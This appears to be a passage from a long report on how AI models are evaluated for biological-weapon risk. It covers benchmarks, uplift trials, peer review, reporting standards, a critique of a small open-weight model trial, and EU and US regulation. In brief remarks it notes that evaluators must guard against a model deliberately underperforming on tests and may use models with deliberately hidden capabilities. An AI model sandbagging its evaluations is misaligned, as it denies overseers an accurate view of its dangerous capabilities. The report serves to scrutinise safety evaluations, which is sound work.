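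Benchmark scores also tend to rise together. Suppose three past models scored 40, 50 and 60 on both benchmark A and benchmark B, and trials found uplifts of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. A formula that multiplies the A score by 0.03 fits these results perfectly, and so does one that multiplies the B score by 0.03. If a new model scores 90 on A and 60 on B, the first formula predicts an uplift of 2.7 and the second predicts 1.8. We can't tell from the earlier trials which formula is better.

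The uplift figures are noisy and inconsistent. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift for Claude Opus 4 of 2.5 on planning how to acquire a weapon and 1.82 on a written virus-reconstruction task. The model's benchmark scores were the same in both cases, so the formula would have to predict the same uplift. Only one of the nine evaluations has public data, which makes it hard to put the results on a common scale.

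The uplift ratio, U, is infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that AI has made something newly possible. But if the true success rate without AI were 6%, a control group of ten would have no successes 54% of the time. The formula for predicting uplift from benchmark scores also has no constant term, so it would predict an uplift of 0 for a model that scored zero on every benchmark, even though a model with no effect has an uplift of 1. Adding a constant would fix this but would require estimating one more number.

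Researchers could learn more from each trial by giving several groups different models, or by trying to predict success at each step rather than one overall figure. They could also combine the benchmarks into a single score, which would leave only one weight to estimate. This would hide differences between benchmarks, but a handful of trials might show whether higher scores go with greater uplift. Even a reliable formula might fail for a much stronger model. SecureBio notes that coding agents spread very quickly once they became good enough for many real jobs, and nobody knows where a similar jump might come in biology.

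### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers.

| Tier | Kind of evidence | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arguments from history, expert interviews and forecasts | Showing that the question deserves study | Unlikely to convince a sceptic |
| 2 | Tests of a model at a computer | Comparing models cheaply and ruling out capabilities | Nobody understands well how scores relate to harm |
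| 3 | Uplift studies in real laboratories | Measuring what people achieve with AI | Slow, expensive and easy to design badly |
| 4 | Actual incidents and near misses | Showing that AI-enabled harm can happen | Comes too late, and AI's role may be hard to prove |

SecureBio assigns no tier to demonstrations, such as a striking conversation with a chatbot, and sees them as a way to present evidence, not a substitute for it. Within tier 2, which is very broad, it considers a complex design task for an agent much more convincing than a multiple-choice test of college virology. A good tier 2 study may also be stronger evidence than a poor tier 3 study. SecureBio describes trials with ten friends and a rented laboratory as hardly better than anecdotes, and considers only Active Site's trial large enough so far.

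Critics object that benchmarks miss the obstacles that stop real attackers. University of Cambridge researchers observe that many assessments look at the design stage, but anyone developing a biological weapon would still have to test it repeatedly in the physical world. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that what matters is whether a person can carry out and troubleshoot protocols at the bench and make the small decisions that published methods leave out.

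SecureBio accepts that laboratory studies are stronger evidence, but says that evaluators can't run one for every model release, that waiting for better evidence has drawbacks, and that benchmarks can provide evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Jia and colleagues add that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience may be a weaker barrier than critics assume.

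The reply is convincing for low scores, provided the elicitation was good, and for tracking how quickly models improve. It answers the objection about high scores less well, because a model that passes a benchmark may still fail to help anyone in a laboratory. SecureBio also has an interest in the reputation of benchmarks because it builds them, although its essay lists their faults at length.

A clear positive laboratory result stays useful longer than a null one. A reader replied to SecureBio that if one model gives people real uplift, its successors presumably do too, so the question becomes whether their safeguards work. A null result doesn't support a similar inference about later models, so Active Site's null result is becoming less informative with each release.

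### The minimum evidence for a validated method

A validated benchmark would need a written account of the ability it measures and the step in a threat model where that ability matters. Experts who did not write the tasks should agree that the tasks require that ability, and evaluators should show that models can't do well through shortcuts. A second team should be able to test the same model and get the same score within a stated margin. Where experts or LLMs grade the answers, the evaluators should publish the graders' level of agreement, corrected for chance.

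A developer that uses a low score to rule out a capability also needs to estimate the test's detection rate (how often it finds the capability in models that have it), ideally using models in which someone has deliberately hidden the capability. The developer should then report the chance that a low-scoring model has the capability, under both an optimistic and a pessimistic detection rate.

Finally, the method should have predicted a result in advance. Before a trial begins, evaluators could use their benchmarks to forecast how much each of two or three models will help participants, register the forecasts, and compare them with the results. One success would not prove much, but without such a test the only support for a method is its designers' judgement. The trial would need enough participants to tell a good forecast from a bad one, and the evaluators would have to state which people,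 tasks and models the result covers.

No published biological evaluation appears to meet all these conditions. Several come close on question quality and score consistency, which evaluators can check at a computer. Detection rates and forecasts of laboratory results are much rarer, and a developer needs both if it relies on a low score to justify a release.

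## Which methods have been peer-reviewed, and what outsiders can check

No biological evaluation appears to be fully validated, so it matters whether people other than its designers have examined it closely. This is usually done through peer review, but few evaluations of AI's biological risks have clearly been peer-reviewed. Outsiders can check the others only as far as the designers let them.

### Where each method appeared

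The table describes the version of each work that evaluators usually cite. A journal or conference may accept a preprint later, so "not as a preprint" doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the work.

| Work | What it is | Published as | Peer-reviewed | What outsiders can see | Repeated by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Questions on hazardous knowledge | Paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2024 | Yes | All the questions | Developers run it on new models |
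| LabSafety Bench | Questions on laboratory accidents | Article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026 | Yes | Paper and questions | No known repeat |
| ProteinGym | Tests of predictions about proteins | Paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, 2023 | Yes | The data | Developers run it on new models |
| Pannu and colleagues' list of capabilities | Framework | Article in *PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025 | Yes | The whole argument | No measurements to repeat |
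| Zhang and colleagues' novice study | Uplift study at a computer | Preprint, also listed by the conference ICLR, 2026 | Probably, at an unstated level | Paper; some questions are private | No known repeat |
| Active Site's trial | Uplift study in a laboratory | Preprint | Not as a preprint | Paper and registered plan | No repeat, but one reanalysis |
| Los Alamos pilot | Uplift study in a laboratory | Preprint | Not as a preprint | Paper | No known repeat |
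| LAB-Bench | Research questions | Preprint | Not as a preprint | Paper and public questions | Developers run it on new models |
| VCT | Troubleshooting questions | Preprint | Not as a preprint | Paper; questions are private | Developers run it on new models |
| ABC-Bench and ABLE | Tasks for agents | Preprints | Not as preprints | Papers | Reflection AI ran two ABC-Bench tasks |
| BioTIER | Refusal benchmark | Preprint | Not as a preprint | Paper | Reflection AI ran it on 13 models |
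| RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal | Refusal benchmarks | Preprints | Not as preprints | Papers | No known repeat |
| Global Risk Index | Expert ratings of biological tools | Institute report | Under the institutes' own rules | Report | No known repeat |
| Developers' uplift trials | Mostly graded plans | System cards | No | Summary figures | Rarely, and by the same developer |

Four works in the table have clearly passed peer review, and WMDP is the only one designed to measure knowledge that could help with misuse. LabSafety Bench concerns accidents, and ProteinGym measures how well models predict the behaviour of proteins in general. Pannu and colleagues' article is a framework, so its reviewers could judge whether the argument was sound but had no experimental results to check. None of the four measures how much AI helps a person.

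The computer-based novice study by Zhang and colleagues was probably peer-reviewed, but it's unclear how rigorously. ICLR's website lists the paper for its 2026 meeting without saying whether it was accepted for the main conference or a workshop.

Running a test on a new model also doesn't replicate the original study. When Reflection AI runs VCT on Beam, it learns how well Beam scores, but not whether VCT's answer key is right or whether a second group of virologists would also score about 22%. Replicating a study of people would require recruiting new participants and seeing whether the result held, which nobody appears to have done for any of the trials in the table.

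### Why so much stays outside peer review

Developers release models faster than journals can review papers about them. SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. A journal might have needed several months to review its report, and by then OpenAI would already have made its release decision. SecureBio has since assessed a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. McCaslin and colleagues add that teams often run and interpret these tests under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely and leaves little time to catch them.

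Hazardous content is a second obstacle to peer review, although it is a stronger reason for keeping the questions secret than for the lack of review. A journal could show the questions in confidence to a few cleared reviewers and publish only the results. But few people have both the right expertise and clearance, and many journals expect authors to share the data behind their findings.

Developers also control access to the models. Only OpenAI, for example, can provide an unreleased OpenAI model or a version with its filters off. Reviewers usually can't rerun tests on these models, and a year later perhaps no outsider can, because the company may have withdrawn them. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

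Finally, developers have little reason to seek peer review. A company can publish a system card on the day it releases a model, without anyone's approval, whereas a journal might ask it to run more tests or withdraw a claim.

### What passing review does not establish

Reviewers judge whether a paper's methods support its claims. A developer or regulator who uses those methods to make a decision is often making a different claim, which the reviewers did not assess.

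ProteinGym was designed to test how well models predict the effects of mutations, which is useful for designing medicines and enzymes, and conference reviewers assessed it for that purpose. Evo 2's evaluators later used it to check whether leaving certain viruses out of the training data had worked. That may be a sensible use, but the original review did not cover how low a score must be to show that the model is safe to release.

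A reviewed method can also become less useful after publication. Reviewers accepted WMDP in 2024, when it still separated strong models from weak ones. It is now largely saturated, so a developer learns much less from a new model's high score.

Peer review doesn't catch every problem within a paper either. The summary on ICLR's website still presents the novice study's odds ratio of 4.16 as an increase in accuracy. The error doesn't change the main conclusion, but a policymaker who reads only the summary would get the wrong number.

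Peer review is still useful because reviewers can notice a missing control group or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, and authors often fix such problems in advance because they expect someone to look. But readers still need to judge whether the method suits the decision they are making.

### An early critique: "the reality of AI and biorisk"

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the published evidence on two ways AI might increase biological risk: LLMs could help people find information and plan an attack, and biological AI models could help them design something harmful. It found the evidence thin and described the research on both as young, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency.

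For LLMs, they found four studies with human participants. In the first, from 2023, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. The study concluded that LLMs would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But no group did the exercise with only the internet, so the study couldn't show what the chatbots had added.

RAND's study, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's, with 100, included internet-only groups, and neither found a statistically significant difference between those groups and the ones with AI access. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't give the number of participants or say whether the difference was statistically significant. Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four studies, so they were not fully independent of one another.

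Peppin and colleagues also argued that getting information is only an early step on the path to harm. At the time, they knew of no study linking access to an LLM with success at any later step. They were similarly cautious about biological AI models. For example, AlphaFold's predicted structures worked less well than experimentally measured ones when researchers used them to search for drugs.

They concluded from this evidence that the studies were too immature to support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons, and that the LLMs of 2024 did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. The first conclusion is well supported, but it weakens the second, because immature studies can't show that an effect is absent any better than they can show that it is present.

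A short calculation shows how large an effect the early studies could have missed. When researchers compare the average scores of two groups of *n* people, the smallest difference they can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is about

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / *n*)

The two numbers in brackets correspond to the usual 5% significance test and 80% power. If OpenAI split its 50 experts evenly, *n* was 25 and *d* is about 0.8, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so "no significant uplift" was a fair description of the result but weak evidence that GPT-4 didn't help.

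Peppin and colleagues also had some commercial ties. The lead author worked for the research arm of Cohere and one co-author worked for Mistral AI, both of which develop LLMs. Most of the others worked at universities or the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Anyone can check the paper's argument against the studies it cites.

Researchers have since answered some of these criticisms. Active Site's trial tested novices in a laboratory, the kind of study the critics had found missing, although it was also too small to exclude a moderate effect. The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues found a large and significant effect, so not every comparison with the internet now has a null result. Other researchers have used AI to design working bacterial viruses, so the 2024 account of biological tools looks dated.

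Their advice to study the whole path to harm has been harder to follow. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to find materials or avoid detection. No published trial combines those steps with the laboratory work.

### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

Six months later, Epoch AI asked whether developers' own tests measured the risk that an amateur could make a biological weapon. Anson Ho and Arden Berg reviewed recent model releases from eight companies. Anthropic had reported the most biological evaluations, with ten for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini, and Google DeepMind and Meta had published less detail. Ho and Berg found no biological evaluations reported by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

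Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common public ones were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP. Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative than the others. In LAB-Bench's protocol questions, for instance, models must find errors that the designers added to published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

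They also tried to interpret the private tests, but often couldn't. For one trial, Anthropic had treated a fivefold uplift as a sign of significant additional risk. The group with only internet access had scored 25%, so if scores can't exceed 100%, the largest possible uplift is fourfold and no model could reach the threshold. The scale may have gone higher, but Anthropic hadn't published its range, even though doing so would hardly have helped an attacker.

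Companies also used different private tests, so readers rarely knew how one company's model would do on another company's tests. A model could look safer only because its developer had tested it less thoroughly.

In their review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger either. Peppin and colleagues had instead treated weak evidence as a reason to doubt the concern, so the two reviews disagree more about who should bear the burden of proof than about the studies.

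In June 2025, VCT was the one common public benchmark that Epoch AI considered unsaturated. In April 2026, according to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on it and beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio had seen only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, do so. Evaluators no longer learn much about the best models by comparing them with these experts, but VCT can still separate models, because even GPT-5.5 got almost half the questions wrong. This fits Ellison and colleagues' finding that the harder tasks in biology benchmarks still distinguish between models.

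Outsiders have also filled some of the gaps companies left. Reflection AI ran its biological tests on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the companies for which Epoch AI had found nothing. The results make the models easier to compare, but they come from a competitor and don't show what the two companies knew about their models before releasing them.

Laboratory trials now exist as well. Ho and Berg had warned that such a trial may overstate the danger if it supplies equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, and understate it if the participants have less time and motivation than an attacker. Both warnings apply to Active Site's trial, which provided the equipment and lasted eight weeks.

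### Assessors who publish their rules

Independent assessors, unlike journals, can examine a model before its release. SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how the organisation tries to conduct such assessments honestly. The document builds on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations.

Under its rules, SecureBio may charge a company for the cost of an assessment, but the payment can't depend on the result, and SecureBio discloses whether it was paid. It chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions. The developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but can't have results removed because they are unfavourable. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

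Other rules protect the tests. SecureBio keeps some tasks to itself and compares models' scores on these with their scores on shared tasks. A much higher score on the shared tasks could mean that a model has seen them. SecureBio also puts "canary strings" in its tests, which are unusual text that makes leaked copies easy to find. Companies aren't allowed to train on the tests, and they receive only summary scores for the private ones, so they can't work on individual questions.

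SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 is an example of these rules in practice. SecureBio published its own report, listed the versions it had tested and explained that OpenAI had switched off the biological content filter. Three of its biologists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours questioning the model. They found that its refusals sometimes contained part of an answer, which a refusal rate alone would not have shown.

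Access was still a problem. SecureBio asks developers for model versions without filters or safety training, but the GPT-5.5 versions it tested evidently still had some safety training, because they refused many of the protein-design tasks in ABLE. SecureBio said it couldn't draw firm conclusions from the few attempts that weren't refused. Assessors can't force a developer to remove this kind of limit, though they can insist on reporting it.

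A detailed report also lets readers question the assessor's figures. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, based on at least ten runs. The margin appears to cover only variation between runs. With 322 questions, the true score on questions of this kind could easily be five points higher or lower. The model would still score far above the experts, who got about 22%, but this uncertainty matters when comparing two models with similar scores.

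SecureBio's published rules are no substitute for outside review, because SecureBio wrote them itself, decides when publishing a report is appropriate, and has no editor who could reject its work. The field is also small. SecureBio's researchers built VCT, ABC-Bench, ABLE and BioTIER, and some of them helped to write the novice study by Zhang and colleagues, the reanalysis of Active Site's trial and the leading standard for reporting evaluations. Much of the evidence therefore relies on the same people's judgement, as it did when Gryphon Scientific was involved in most of the early trials. This overlap is not evidence of bias, but a second group that built its own tests and reached the same conclusions would strengthen the evidence more than another SecureBio benchmark would.

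### Publishing the paper but restricting the data

A journal article can go through peer review even if some of its data are too sensitive to release. In October 2025, *Science* published a Microsoft-led study by Wittmann and colleagues on how companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. Anyone can read the article, but scientists who want the sensitive data and code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the non-profit organisation that holds them. IBBIS grants access in tiers according to how hazardous the material is.

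This arrangement separates two decisions that journals usually make together: whether a finding deserves publication and whether everyone should have the data. Approved scientists can try to reproduce the study, while other readers have to trust them and IBBIS. IBBIS has to treat applicants fairly, including those who want to criticise the study, and someone has to fund its work for as long as the data remain sensitive.

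AI evaluators could use the same approach for transcripts, expert answers and marking schemes. The reanalysis of Active Site's trial shows how useful this could be, since it used the participants' records to find faulty DNA designs that no reader could have discovered from the published success rates.

Benchmark questions are harder to share in this way because each new reader makes them slightly more likely to end up in a model's training data. A custodian could run the benchmark for applicants without giving them the questions, or let reviewers see a sample on the custodian's own computers.

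### A standard for reporting: STREAM

Readers can check more if developers describe their tests properly. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard that lists what a model report should include about a chemical or biological evaluation. They consulted 23 experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society, and compared their aim to that of CONSORT, guidelines that made reports of medical trials more complete.

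Readers can score a report against the criteria, which fall under six headings, and developers can use a three-page template to write one. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Developers could then no longer use the danger as a general excuse for omitting details.

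STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how well it is designed, so a developer could get full marks for a bad benchmark by reporting it completely. The main criteria were written for benchmarks. Most also apply to uplift studies, for which an appendix gives only preliminary guidance.

### Applying STREAM to the Beam trial

Reflection AI's small trial of Beam tested whether the open-weight model would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. An outside company recruited people with no background in science or engineering and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus, relying only on the assigned model and doing no laboratory work.

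| STREAM heading | What a report should include | What Reflection reported |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, an example task, and results that would rule the capability in or out | A novice planning to make a known virus; no result that would rule uplift in or out |
| Construction and grading | The number of items, how experts wrote the marking scheme, and how far graders agreed | 14 weighted pass-or-fail items from outside specialists; one expert grader and no measure of agreement |
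| Elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards and methods for getting its best performance | An unnamed pre-launch version of Beam; nothing about safeguards |
| Performance | Typical scores, uncertainty and results under other conditions | Averages, medians and individual scores; no confidence interval |
| Baseline | Who or what the model was compared with, and how | Ten people with Kimi K3; nobody without AI |
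| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have contradicted it, forecasts and time for review | A conclusion and a frank list of limitations; no condition that would have contradicted it |

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and the other nine in that group averaged about 1.1. The median was zero in both groups, because nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero.

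Only three people scored above zero, and two of them had Kimi K3. If the models were equally helpful, at least two of the three would be in the Kimi K3 group half the time, so the result gives almost no evidence that either model helps novices more often. If 10% of people could score above zero with Beam and 20% could with Kimi K3, a trial would need about 155 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test.

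Reflection AI acknowledges that the trial was small, that the difference wasn't statistically significant and that one outlier had a large influence on the result. It then concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support this, because it had no group without AI. If people with only the internet would all have scored zero, the plan that scored 56 might indicate substantial uplift from Kimi K3.

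Even without that problem, ten people are too few to support a reassuring conclusion. None of the ten people with Beam came close to a score of 56. But even if a quarter of all such novices could come close with Beam's help, a group of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

The missing information about safeguards also matters, because Beam's refusals, rather than a lack of knowledge, may explain why people scored lower with it. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Refusals would be a real safety advantage in a hosted model, but users may be able to remove them from an open-weight model, so the trial should have included a version of Beam without them. Reflection also says that Kimi K3 used its maximum reasoning setting but doesn't give Beam's setting, so readers can't tell whether the two were comparable.

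The marking scheme's designers deliberately left out several key items so that the scheme itself wouldn't be hazardous. This was responsible, but it means a plan could get a high score and still lack something essential, or include it and get no credit for it. An independent body with access to a fuller scheme could have checked whether the omissions affected the ranking.

The trial does support the narrower claim that ten novices with Beam did not, on average, write better plans than ten with Kimi K3. Reflection AI used the trial as one of several pieces of evidence that Beam adds little risk beyond existing open-weight models, and Kimi K3 was a reasonable comparison for that purpose. Beam scored lower than Kimi K3 on some of the biological knowledge tests, which fits the claim, but slightly higher on others.

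Reflection could fill several of the gaps without another trial. It could name the version of Beam it used, describe which safeguards were active, and have a second expert mark the 20 plans without knowing which model had helped. To measure uplift, it would need new participants, including a group with no AI. It would also need a different task or marking scheme, because 17 of the 20 people scored zero on this one.

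## What the law asks of evaluations and what official guidance says

Peer review and reporting standards such as STREAM are voluntary, but some developers have legal duties to evaluate their models. A law can require a test without explaining how to run it, while detailed official guidance can be optional. The rules in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China can be compared by who must evaluate, which biological risk they cover, what they require of the method, and who checks the result.

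### Who must evaluate in the European Union

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing. Broadly, these models are among the most capable available and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to count if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 doesn't mention biology or identify a protocol for testing any particular risk.

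The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies most of the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the independent experts who drafted its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers can show compliance with the Act by other suitable methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta, for example, declined to sign in July 2025 but must still comply with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

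One of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess is that a model enables attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials. For example, a model might make such a weapon significantly easier for malicious actors to develop or use, or significantly increase the harm they could do. Because the risk includes accidents, it covers biosafety in the ordinary sense, which few published evaluations test. A signatory could use a test such as LabSafety Bench for this, but the Code gives no examples. The Code also doesn't define "significantly", so, like the developers' own thresholds, it leaves open how large an effect must be to count.

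A specialised protein-design tool falls outside the chapter, which covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. But signatories must test a model with the kind of tools they expect it to have once deployed. If customers commonly connect an LLM agent to protein-design software, testing the LLM alone probably wouldn't be enough.

### What the Code requires of a test

Signatories can run quick automated checks during development without meeting any particular standard. But evaluations in the full assessment before a model goes on the market must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which Samwald and colleagues divide into three qualities.

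| Quality | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The results are as accurate as possible within the test setting | Large enough samples; measured statistical power; repeated runs; keeping test questions out of training data; blind grading or reported agreement between graders |
| External validity | The results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use and how varied it is |
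| Reproducibility | Other researchers can get consistent results under the same conditions | Peer review; independent repeats; giving the AI Office the data and code; using public tools |

A developer that met all these sensible criteria would produce better evidence than most system cards contain. But the right-hand column lists examples, not requirements, and none specifies a number. Active Site's trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A signatory could report a similar chance without breaching any stated minimum, although the AI Office might object that the sample was too small.

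The examples for external validity are the easiest to satisfy. A provider can document how a harmless laboratory task differs from a harmful one without showing that success at the harmless task predicts success at the harmful one. The entry on peer review is also easy to satisfy, since a provider could cite a successful review as evidence of reproducibility even if nobody had repeated the evaluation.

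The rules on elicitation are stricter. Signatories must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. The work needed to match misuse actors depends on the scenario. A few good prompts may be enough if the imagined attacker is a novice with a chatbot, but matching a well-funded team could mean retraining an open-weight model on biological data. Signatories write the scenarios themselves, and leaving out the well-funded team would make their testing easier.

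The Code also suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. SecureBio had early versions of GPT-5.5 for about a week. That doesn't show a breach, because the 20-day figure is an example and other groups also tested the model. Even 20 business days would be far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, in which the participants' work alone took eight weeks. The Code lists human uplift studies only as one possible method, alongside question sets, red-teaming and several others.

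The Code also describes who is qualified to run the tests. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A member could show this with a PhD, peer-reviewed publications, three years of relevant work, or by having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used. Accepting widely used methods matters in biology, where developers rely heavily on preprints such as VCT.

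RAND's unofficial suggestions from May 2025, which providers have no duty to follow, come closer to a manual. They use the Code's three qualities and give advice on uplift studies and benchmarks at the design, implementation, execution and documentation stages.

### When outside evaluators are necessary

Signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well. An evaluator is independent if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and is free to reach its own conclusions. It is unclear whether a fee counts as financial dependence. SecureBio accepts payment for its costs but not payment that depends on the result. This policy may satisfy the definition if no single client provides too much of its income.

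If a signatory searches early and finds no suitable outside evaluators, it can go ahead without them. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Another exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must not score higher than the earlier one on any relevant lightweight benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error, and there must be no other reason to expect more risk. Suppose two models are equally capable and chance decides which scores higher on each benchmark. Without the margin of error, the new model would qualify half the time on one benchmark but only about once in 1,000 times on ten independent benchmarks, so providers would have an incentive to run fewer tests. The Code also lets providers disregard minor increases in capability, but it gives no figure for either allowance.

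The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have gone through the full assessment. The provider must also know enough about the earlier model to carry out that assessment itself. Reflection AI, which compared Beam with Kimi K3, would probably struggle to meet this condition for a rival's model, even one with open weights.

### What the AI Office sees and can do

The provider is the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must define "measurable" levels of risk and add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, but it chooses the levels itself. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published thresholds contain no numbers, so deciding whether they are measurable enough takes judgement.

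That task falls to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Before release, signatories send it a report with all relevant evaluation results, how they ran and scored the tests, how they elicited the model's abilities, and any comparison with humans. They must also explain why the risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report covers much of what STREAM recommends, but most of this information stays with the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

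The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but too few to find occasional faults reliably. If a grader had marked 5% of the answers wrongly, five samples would have only a 23% chance of including at least one of those answers.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

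The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests covered safety, including independent external evaluations. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

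The requests followed incidents in which AI agents had attacked other companies' systems, and biology wasn't the main reason for them. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the risks were currently mostly in cybersecurity, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She described the use of AI to develop biological weapons as a more serious risk for the future.

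It's also unclear how well the Commission could test a model for biological risk. Earlier in 2026 it had to rely on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings. By September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was building its own secure test environments. Those would give officials somewhere to run a model, but they would still need biological tests and people able to interpret them.

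The AI Office is still working out how it will interpret parts of the Code. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes a July 2026 meeting with signatories about "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what existing models make possible. The AI Office said providers could use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. An argument like Reflection AI's, that Beam adds little to existing open-weight models, might therefore face close scrutiny in the EU.

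Guidance on outside evaluation is also unsettled. The European Commission's AI Office has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and plans another workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, who would have access to a company's models, staff and documents much as an employee does. The Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November 2026, includes questions about who should qualify, what they should see, and when a company may delay or redact their findings.

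### United States: voluntary federal guidance

The main federal guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST describes it as voluntary best practices for identifying, measuring and reducing risks to public safety and national security. The agency released the second public draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first, and added an overview of existing ways to evaluate models.

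Appendix D of the draft covers chemical and biological misuse, but it gives developers "considerations" rather than a protocol. In March, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked NIST to make the appendix more detailed. Part of the draft's original mandate came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump had revoked that January.

US officials have also looked at the specialised tools that the EU Code leaves out. *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), an official request for public comment, covers protein-design tools, viral vector design tools, genome assembly tools and autonomous experimental platforms. It doesn't require developers to test anything.

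In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI runs unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with biosecurity among its priorities, and works with companies under voluntary agreements. It can download and test an open-weight model without permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

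The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported it that month under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own testing policy, but would find it harder to judge whether the company's biological tests were good enough, because there is no agreed standard for them.

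### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and summarise the results of those assessments when they release a new frontier model.

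The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer couldn't use this exclusion just because another company's chatbot gave the same answer.

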